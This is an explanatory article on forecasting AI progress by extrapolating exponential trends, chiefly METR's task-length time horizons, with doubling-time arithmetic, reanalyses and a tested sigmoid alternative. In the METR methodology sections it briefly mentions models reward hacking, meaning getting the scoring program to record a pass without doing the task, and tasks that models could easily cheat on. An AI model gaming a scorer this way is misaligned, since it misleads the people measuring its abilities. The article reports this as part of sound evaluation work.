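# Extrapolating exponential trends in AI: task length, compute, algorithmic efficiency and the number of running copies

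## How a trend becomes a forecast

Four measures of artificial intelligence (AI) that recur in forecasts have grown exponentially for years, multiplying by roughly the same factor in each period. They are the length of task that an AI model can complete, the computing power used to make and run models, the efficiency of the algorithms, and the number of copies of a model that can run at once. Forecasters assume that a measure will keep growing at the same rate and calculate when it will reach a level that matters, such as when a model can complete a task that takes a skilled person a month.

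Moore's law is a famous precedent for this method. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that the doubling would continue. According to The Indian Express, Moore's law lasted more than fifty years, and a chart by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) now plays the same role in the AI boom. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its chart plots the length of task that each model can complete against the model's release date.

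### What the four quantities measure

Most of the models discussed here are language models, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer runs text, code and practice problems through the model and adjusts these numbers after each batch to improve the output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Inference means running the finished model. The model processes and produces text as tokens, which are pieces of words. Each token takes some computation, so a company's chips limit how many tokens it can produce per second. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and a frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at its release.

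Task length describes what one copy of a model can do. The standard measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

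Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps records of models, chips and data centres. Its report *AI in 2030* treats growth in computing power as the key to AI progress, with better algorithms and data as further important factors. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. If physical compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient (a round number for illustration), effective compute grows fifteenfold.

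The number of running copies determines how much work gets done. It rises when companies install more chips or when models become cheaper to run. Epoch AI's upper bound on the number of AI agents that could soon exist is nearly 2 billion, if they all run on cheap models (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An agent here is a model with tools and a loop that lets it take many steps on its own.

Running more copies of a model does not simply make up for a short task horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier work can understand. A billion copies with a one-hour horizon could finish a vast number of one-hour jobs and still fail at a month-long project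 in which each step builds on earlier ones. Estimating how much research labour AI could supply therefore requires both the number of copies and their task horizon, and projecting either one requires figures for compute and algorithmic efficiency.

### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

Exponential growth is usually described by its doubling time, d. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A doubling time of seven months therefore means 3.3-fold growth a year, and one of 3.6 months means tenfold growth. These doubling times differ by a factor of about two, but after three years the slower quantity has grown 35-fold and the faster one a thousandfold.

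On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve stays near the bottom for years and then rises steeply, so the early data are invisible. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiples, so the step from 1 minute to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), and the slope of the line is the growth rate. The scale also makes errors look small, because if a model's true horizon is half the plotted value, its correct position is only slightly below its dot.

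To get a doubling time from data, researchers fit a straight line to the natural logarithm of the measure over time and divide ln 2 by the slope. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, did this for frontier models released from 2019 to early 2025 and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the same method on the horizons at 80% success, with data up to November 2025, and finds 6.8 months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR itself reported a much shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months and put the longest horizons of public models at 27 hours.

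For the other quantities, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* has figures on training runs and new chips, and Epoch AI's chip production data cover the total stock of computing capacity. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) measures how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how much agent work the world's AI chips could support. Where a source gives only a yearly rate or a doubling time, the formula above gives the other.

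| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, long-run | 3.4× | 6.8 months | 2019 to early 2025 | Kwa and colleagues |
| Time horizon, latest | 10× | 3.6 months | reported November 2026 | METR |
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Total capacity of AI chips | 3.3× | 7 months | since 2022 | Epoch AI |
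| Capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Cost of a given benchmark score | falls 13× | halves in 3.2 months | since 2023 | Roodman |
| Capacity for running agents | 4.6× | 5.5 months | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Li |

These rates are estimates, and some are imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for training compute runs from fourfold to sixfold growth a year, which means a doubling time of 4.6 to 6 months. Algorithmic efficiency has no row because researchers have to infer it. The closest observable measure is the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test, but that cost also reflects cheaper chips and what sellers choose to charge. The rate of decline also varies enormously with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates ranging from about threefold to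 a thousandfold a year.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a widely used score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024. This linear rise can still correspond to exponential growth in time horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months.

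### From a rate to a date

The extrapolation itself is one line of algebra. If the horizon today is H0 and it doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

and the wait until it reaches some target H* is

t = d × log2(H*/H0).

The logarithm counts the doublings still to go, and d is the time each one takes.

This forecast starts from METR's figure of 27 hours in November 2026. A month of full-time work, which Kwa and colleagues put at about 167 hours, is 6.2 times as long, or 2.6 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models reach a one-month horizon after 9.5 months, in September 2027. If it doubles every seven months, they reach it after 18 months, in the middle of 2028. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, which takes 22 months at the fast rate (autumn 2028) and 43 at the slow one (summer 2030).

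If the true horizon today is half the assumed 27 hours, every target is one more doubling away, so the dates slip by 3.6 months at the fast doubling time and by seven months at the slow one. An error in the doubling time shifts the dates more because it changes the length of every remaining doubling. Going from 3.6 months to seven delays the work-year forecast by 21 months. At the fast rate, an error in the starting value would cause the same delay only if the true horizon today were 28 minutes.

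This is why Kwa and colleagues could allow for a tenfold error in their absolute measurements and still expect that within a decade AI agents will complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which would shift the forecast by a little under two years at the slow rate.

The starting value matters more for near targets. Lee cites a margin of error of 5 to 66 hours on one model's horizon, a range of 3.7 doublings, which is more than it takes to get from 27 hours to a work-month. The starting value also depends on the success rate chosen. In 2025, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, and a gap of that size would add seven to nine months to any of the fast dates above.

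So the forecast depends mainly on d, and Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any single horizon, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's score and leaves the slope much the same. The slope does depend on which models go into the fit. With all the data from 2019 on, their central date for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. With only the models of 2024 and 2025, about half the probability fell in late 2026 and 2027. They had little confidence in that second fit, which rested on seven models, though METR's latest doubling time is much closer to it than to the long-run trend.

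### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue from these trends tend to treat three claims as one: that the measured trend is exponential, that it will continue, and that reaching a particular level will have a particular effect in the world. Someone can accept one of these claims and still doubt the next.

The evidence that the trend is exponential is fairly good. METR found that an exponential curve fit the 2019–2025 horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A constant growth rate for the whole period is still an approximation. Epoch AI found that several capability measures sped up around 2024, when the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) came out. The speed-up may be weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

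A good fit to past data does little to show whether a trend will continue. A quantity that grows towards a ceiling along an S-shaped logistic curve looks exponential at first. When it reaches a tenth of the ceiling, it is still growing at nine-tenths of its original percentage rate, and noisy data can easily hide the difference. METR declined to fit a logistic curve because it saw no sign of slowing and because tiny changes in the data would have produced very different estimates of the ceiling.

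A trend can also continue at a different rate. In 1975, Moore revised his law from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years. Over ten years, that change reduces the predicted growth in components per chip from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

The causes of a trend give better grounds for judging whether it will continue. The cost of frontier training runs is growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate a run that costs $100 million today would cost more than $50 billion in five years. Growth in some inputs has already slowed. The capacity of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that Epoch AI expects growth in capacity for running agents to slow too. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times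 as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity had grown 4.6-fold, and the total cannot grow faster than the additions to it for long. Kwa and colleagues, however, think that AI that automates AI research would probably steepen the trend.

The charts give the least support to the claim about real-world effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates what a system can do from its deployment, and deployment from the transformation of society. It cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap may come from the wording of the questions, which can shift such answers by ten years or more. The rest is the time respondents expect between a capability and its use.

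METR says explicitly that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any job in eight-hour pieces. Its tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human times resemble those of a new hire who does not know the project. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes much further and argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That claim is too strong, since models have gone from seconds to a day's work on this measure, but there is a real gap between the benchmark and knowledge work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a test of six models on the organisation's own work tasks. None had met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

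Such a gap matters more to a forecast if it is widening than if it is constant. Naam compares the horizons implied by ECI scores with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the implied horizons 33 and 41 times too long at 80% success, the first figure after Naam's own adjustments. A constant gap of that size is an error in the starting value, and correcting it delays the forecast by five doublings, or about a year and a half at the fast rate. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening. If so, the doubling time is longer for real work than for the benchmark, and correcting the starting value won't fix the forecast.

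## Timed tests of task length

METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, then calculates each model's horizon from how long the people take and how often the model succeeds. It has published three rounds of results since March 2025, each with a different set of tasks. The later rounds give shorter doubling times for recent years, partly because the models improved and partly because the tasks changed.

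### Tasks, scores and human times

The first round used 170 tasks. Kwa and colleagues took 97 from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. These were too hard to reveal differences between the oldest models, so the team wrote 66 more tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, each a single step in a programmer's work.

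One of the short tasks, which takes a programmer about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script (a list of commands for the computer to run) from four files named run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a Python program that tests trades against past data run 30 times faster while still doing everything it did before. This requires writing custom code for a graphics chip. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as a paid project take people about an hour.

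A program scores every result, so the test includes only work that a program can check. METR separately studies work that needs a human judge. Many tasks are pass or fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark at human level. For an HCAST task, the mark is the score that METR asked people to aim for, and for a RE-Bench task, it is the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

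The people METR times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models and asks them to finish as fast as they can. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average on the logarithmic scale that keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.

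Leaving out people's failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because those who would have taken longest often give up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed attempts and found time horizons 28–47% longer, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more.

A task's measured length depends heavily on who is timed. When METR timed people fixing issues in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, someone who already knew the code would need between 3 and 12 minutes for a task that METR rates at an hour.

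Timing people becomes impractical as tasks get longer. One attempt at a 20-hour task takes half a working week, and about half of all attempts at the longer tasks fail. In the 2025 paper, researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks that had no timed attempts. By January 2026 METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five of them. For the rest it relied on estimates, some of them experts' guesses and others the times that testers took while checking that a task worked. Errors in these estimates directly affect the horizons of the best models, because the longest tasks are the only ones those models often fail.

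### From success rates to a horizon

METR runs each model inside a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. METR first chooses and tunes the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks. The model then attempts every test task several times (about eight in the 2025 paper and six now), up to a limit on tokens and time. This produces around a thousand runs per model. Reviewers check any run that looks like a reward hack, where the model gets the scoring program to record a pass without doing the task. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

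The result is a success rate for each task, alongside the human time for that task. To these METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the two numbers that the fit has to find for each model. With natural logarithms the equation simplifies to

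p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the fraction is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit gives less weight to tasks from a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't count as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

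t80 = h/4^(1/β).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is 5.5, which implies a shallow curve with a β of about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed about 13% of the time on a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon (nearly 23 hours), and its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

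Tasks of equal length differ a great deal in how hard they are for a model, so a 50% success rate near the horizon is an average across easier and harder tasks. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length is still a good guide on average. When Kwa and colleagues plotted the models' success rates against the logarithm of human time, a straight line accounted for about 80% of the variation.

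The horizon calculation does not use the model's own working time, though people often take the horizon to be the time an AI can work unattended. METR does not publish those working times because they vary greatly depending on which company runs the model. Much of agents' speed comes from taking fewer steps, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A model that finished an eight-hour task in 40 minutes would get the same credit as one that took all night, while an agent that spent the night repeating a command that didn't work would get none.

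### The trend from 2019 to 2025

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Kwa and colleagues fitted theirs to 12 frontier models and found a doubling time of 207 days. The models range from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), with a horizon of 2 seconds, to its o3 (April 2025), with a horizon of 110 minutes. To get the confidence interval for the doubling time, they randomly resampled the data 10,000 times (families of tasks, then tasks, then runs) and refitted the line each time.

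One weakness of such a long trend line is that the early models' horizons come from questions that take seconds and the later models' from projects that take hours. Success rates also drop abruptly between the two sets of tasks. Kwa and colleagues therefore removed the seconds-long tasks and fitted only the models of 2023 to 2025. Growth was about 20% faster than over the whole period, close enough for them to conclude that the trends agree.

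The horizons at 80% success gave nearly the same doubling time, 204 days. This follows from the formula for t80 if β stays about the same from model to model, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and grows at the same rate.

The failed runs suggest some reasons for the rise in task length. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

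| Reason for failure | GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Reasoned or calculated wrongly | 6 | 7 |
| Planned badly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4's most common fault, repeating an action that had just failed, was rare in o1. A model that recovers from its mistakes can complete more steps before it fails for good, so better recovery lengthens the horizon even where the model is no better at any single step. However, o1's failures came on harder tasks, because it could already do the easier ones, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

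This first round already showed signs that the trend was accelerating. The horizon of o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and a fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

### New tasks in January 2026

METR tested new models on the original 170 tasks through November 2025. By then it had measured horizons for 33 models, and the long-run doubling time had fallen slightly to 196 days. In January 2026 it released a revised suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, after adding 73 tasks and removing 15. METR changed another 53 tasks, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. It also moved its tests to different software, which made only a small difference to the results.

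METR re-tested 14 models on the new suite, but not GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have needed a heavily modified scaffold. To fit the trend since 2019, it therefore combined the old horizons of those three models with the new horizons of the later ones. A fit that starts in 2023 can use only horizons from the new suite, since every model in it, from the first GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, has one.

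| Models in the fit | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to November 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (with three old horizons) |
| 2023 to November 2025 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 to November 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time did not change, but a straight line fit the data slightly less well, as one would expect if growth had sped up partway. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell by a fifth. The set of models was nearly the same as before, so most of that drop came from the change in tasks. The new suite lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. The first GPT-4's horizon went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and Claude Opus 4.5's went from 289 minutes to 320, so the ratio between them rose from 54 to 91.

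The slope depends noticeably on which tasks METR includes. The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211, even though that interval allows for an entirely different set of tasks and the two suites had most of their tasks in common. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones and therefore follow a slightly different trend.

Estimates of a single model's time horizon are even less stable. METR's figures for o3 range from 78 to 121 minutes, depending on the tasks and the testing software.

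### When a model solves nearly every task

A logistic fit needs both successes and failures to estimate a model's time horizon, because successes set the lower limit and failures set the upper one. Once a model solves nearly every task in the suite, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results almost as well as one of 60 hours, and the estimate no longer has an upper limit.

This had begun to happen before the January revision. The old suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 21 hours, 4.4 times the estimate. With 31 such tasks in the new suite, the upper bound fell to 12 hours, 2.3 times the estimate. The problem returned three weeks after the new suite's release, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Lee gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower bound, and the upper bound is 5.5 times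 the estimate.

The long tasks provide only weak evidence of a model's horizon. If all 31 of them took people 16 hours and β was 0.8, as for GPT-5, a model with a 12-hour horizon would solve about 14 of them, and a model with twice that horizon about 18. Chance alone moves such a count by about three in either direction, so the difference from doubling the horizon is barely larger than the noise. Most of the human times are also estimates, which adds further uncertainty.

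A few tasks can also change the result substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR (2026) left those tasks out, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, while most other models' horizons hardly changed. The drop was due to Opus 4.6's high scores on RE-Bench, and METR considers those scores genuine.

Errors in the human times also bias the horizon estimates. If some tasks that METR rates at eight hours really take two, and some rated at two really take eight, the fitted curve falls more gradually with task length than the true success rate does. METR expects this to lower the 80% horizon and, for the strongest models, raise the 50% horizon. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

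In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) called the expanded suite "now nearly saturated". In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

### Harder tasks, and whether the trend has steepened

METR then built a harder set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* to obtain the 3.6-month doubling time and 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November. The 27-hour horizon is a little over three eight-hour days, though some press reports described it as a work week.

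The ceiling makes it harder to tell whether growth has sped up. Kwa and colleagues could trust their slope because most errors shift every model's horizon together. But a missing upper limit affects only the newest models, which are at the end of the trend line, where a wrong value changes the slope most.

The effect can be large, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released about a year earlier, had a horizon of one hour on the January suite. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every three months in between. If the true figure was 5 hours, it doubled about every five months, and if it was 66 hours, about every two. Anyone who saw a new acceleration in the charts of spring 2026 was relying on an estimate consistent with all three rates. Lee warned in April that the apparent acceleration might be an artefact of the test.

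The evidence that growth is faster than it was before 2023 doesn't depend on that model. The January fits stop at Claude Opus 4.5, and METR could still put an upper limit on its horizon. For models since 2023, the interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days on the new tasks, which excludes the seven-month figure. On the old tasks, the interval extends to 211 days and only just includes that figure.

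The November horizon also suggests that growth has been faster than one doubling every seven months. At that rate, the best models would have gone from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 to about 8 hours by November 2026. METR's estimate is 27 hours, more than three times as long. Measurement error could conceivably explain the gap, because human times for long tasks are hard to set and the January revision alone cut one GPT-4 horizon by more than half. But the error would have to be an overestimate, on tasks that METR built for models of this strength.

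The 80% horizons are a further check because they have stayed in the range where METR has plenty of tasks. GPT-5 had the longest in August 2025, at 25 minutes. By May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 4 hours, according to the chart that Naam reproduces. That is 3.3 doublings in nine months, or one every 2.8 months. Part of the rise comes from the change of suite, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If its 80% horizon rose by as much, the doubling time would be 3.4 months. Two models are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but saturation at the long end of the suite is a poor explanation for this rise. The bias from noisy human times is also a poor explanation, because it lowers 80% horizons.

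There is much less reason to think that the doubling time is still shrinking. Kinniment and colleagues' figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the 131 days that METR found in January for models released since 2023 and the 89 days it found for models released since 2024. It almost equals the 109 days that the original tasks gave for models released since 2024. A single change of pace around 2024, followed by steady exponential growth, would produce figures like these. Superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, should have brought the November figure below the January ones, unless the change of tasks hid the effect.

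## Reanalyses of the task-length data

METR publishes the results of individual runs for both versions of its task suite, so other researchers can refit the horizons and the trend with different assumptions. Their reanalyses change individual horizons a good deal but leave the doubling time almost the same. They also show that several curves, including some that level off, fit the data up to early 2026 about equally well.

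### How difficulty depends on task length

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve that can be steep in one place and nearly flat in another:

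ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × f(log2 t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. Each AI model has its own ability a, but all models share the slope b. The function f converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, this is METR's formula with the same slope for every AI model.

The fitted f is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. On tasks of any length, an AI model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon.

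In a second version, Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. Each task gets its own difficulty, which depends partly on its length and partly on its family of similar tasks. This version also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. When an AI model attempts the same task several times, all the attempts succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, whereas METR's formula would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Eight runs of one task therefore provide much less information than one run of each of eight tasks.

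A flexible curve will always fit the data at least as well as a straight line, so a fair test uses data that was left out of the fitting. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each statistical model to four groups and predicted the results for the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out. Keeping families together prevents near-copies of a task from appearing in both the fitting data and the test data. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both new versions beat the straight line on all 12.

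Much of the improvement came from six AI models of the GPT-4 era with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest AI models, so the correction changes the middle of METR's chart but has little effect on the horizons that forecasts start from.

Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the estimated abilities, a, with two constants, and the rescaled values matched METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, a closer match than the spline's own horizons gave. An AI model's ability depends on its results across the whole suite, and the flat stretch is a small part of the suite, so a straight line gives nearly the same abilities as the spline. In METR's formula, ability is simply the logarithm of a time, while the spline version converts ability to a time through f.

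So the vertical axis of METR's chart is close to a scale of general software ability, labelled in minutes. The steady rise on that scale is real, but the accuracy of the labels depends on how ability is converted to time, and METR's January suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours to test that conversion. If difficulty rises more steeply with task length beyond that point, the horizon could grow more slowly even while ability improves at the same pace. If there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises with length, the horizon could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in ability.

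### Errors in the human times

The conversion also depends on how accurate METR's human times are. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the designer of one task points out an obvious error in METR's data, which list 18 hours for the task's easy version and 10 hours for its hard version.

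When ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time barely changed. A systematic error would affect the horizons more. If the people METR timed were all faster or all slower than a typical professional, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

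A 2.3-fold shift is 1.2 doublings (log2(2.3)), which moves a forecast by 4.3 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and by a little over eight months if it is seven months. With the shorter doubling time, the forecast date for a one-month horizon would move from September 2027 to either late April 2027 or mid-January 2028.

This result holds only if the error is the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler notes that the error could differ if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't test. In that case, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

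Random errors have the opposite effect, inflating the horizons of the best AI models. When METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, recent 50% horizons fell by 10–15%. METR also added extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

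The correction hardly changed the 50% horizons of AI models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it also makes the trend less steep. From GPT-4 (4 minutes, March 2023) to Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the average doubling time would rise from 4.6 months to 5.1, still well below seven months.

METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these corrections. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that determined models' horizons in 2025. Because the topics of those tasks are public, a company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar work, even unintentionally.

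### Exponential or sigmoid

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025):

h(d) = K/(1 + e^(−r(d − d0)))

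Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, K is the ceiling and r sets the speed of growth. The date d0 is the inflection point, where the horizon reaches half its ceiling and its monthly gains start to shrink. The best fit put d0 at 6 June 2025, already in the past.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a plateau. They treated an AI model's horizon as the product of its base capability and a boost from reasoning training:

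h(d) = c × B(d) × (1 + g × R(d))

B and R are both sigmoids, c and g are constants, and the R term applies only to reasoning models. In the fitted model, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. On this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning took off just as base capability was flattening. Once reasoning flattened too, growth would stop unless another breakthrough of similar size arrived.

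They compared five curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and METR's horizons:

| Curve | Free parameters in the trend | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 3 | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 6 | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 2 | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 14 | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 6 | 2,875 |

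These errors were measured on the same 15 AI models used to fit the curves, and extra parameters nearly always reduce such in-sample errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and say the comparison is also unfair because they did not fit all the curves by the same criterion. METR's fit minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the table reports errors in minutes.

Scoring in minutes makes the early AI models almost irrelevant. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes adds 188 to the sum of squares, while a 150-fold error on GPT-2's horizon, 5 minutes instead of 2 seconds, adds only 25. The statistical model in the last row becomes METR's exponential when g is zero, so it could have matched METR's score, yet its error is eight times as large. The scores therefore reflect the fitting method at least as much as the shape of the curve.

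AI models released after the data ended provide a better test. The single sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. According to tdo, METR's horizons around that point were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, so the ceiling is roughly 3 hours 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last AI model in the fit, reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks. Even the lower bound that Lee gives for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is above the ceiling. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 is eight times the ceiling, a gap far too large for measurement error to explain.

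The two-part model's forecast was also too low. It stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until July 2026 and then flattened. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's task length of one hour in February 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives between 5 and 6 hours by July 2026, and Opus 4.6 had already passed that in February 2026. The long-run exponential was therefore too low as well, but the forecast that growth would stop was further off.

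Ge and colleagues offered their curve as an alternative hypothesis, not as a rigorous forecast. They could reply that a new breakthrough arrived in 2026, but the claim that growth lasts until breakthroughs stop is compatible with any result unless someone specifies in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

The failure of this sigmoid does not rule out one with a higher ceiling. While the horizon is far below K, the formula is almost exactly

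h(d) ≈ K × e^(r(d − d0)).

Doubling K and moving d0 later by one doubling time leaves this expression unchanged. Early data can therefore be enough to estimate the growth rate r well and still contain almost no information about the ceiling K.

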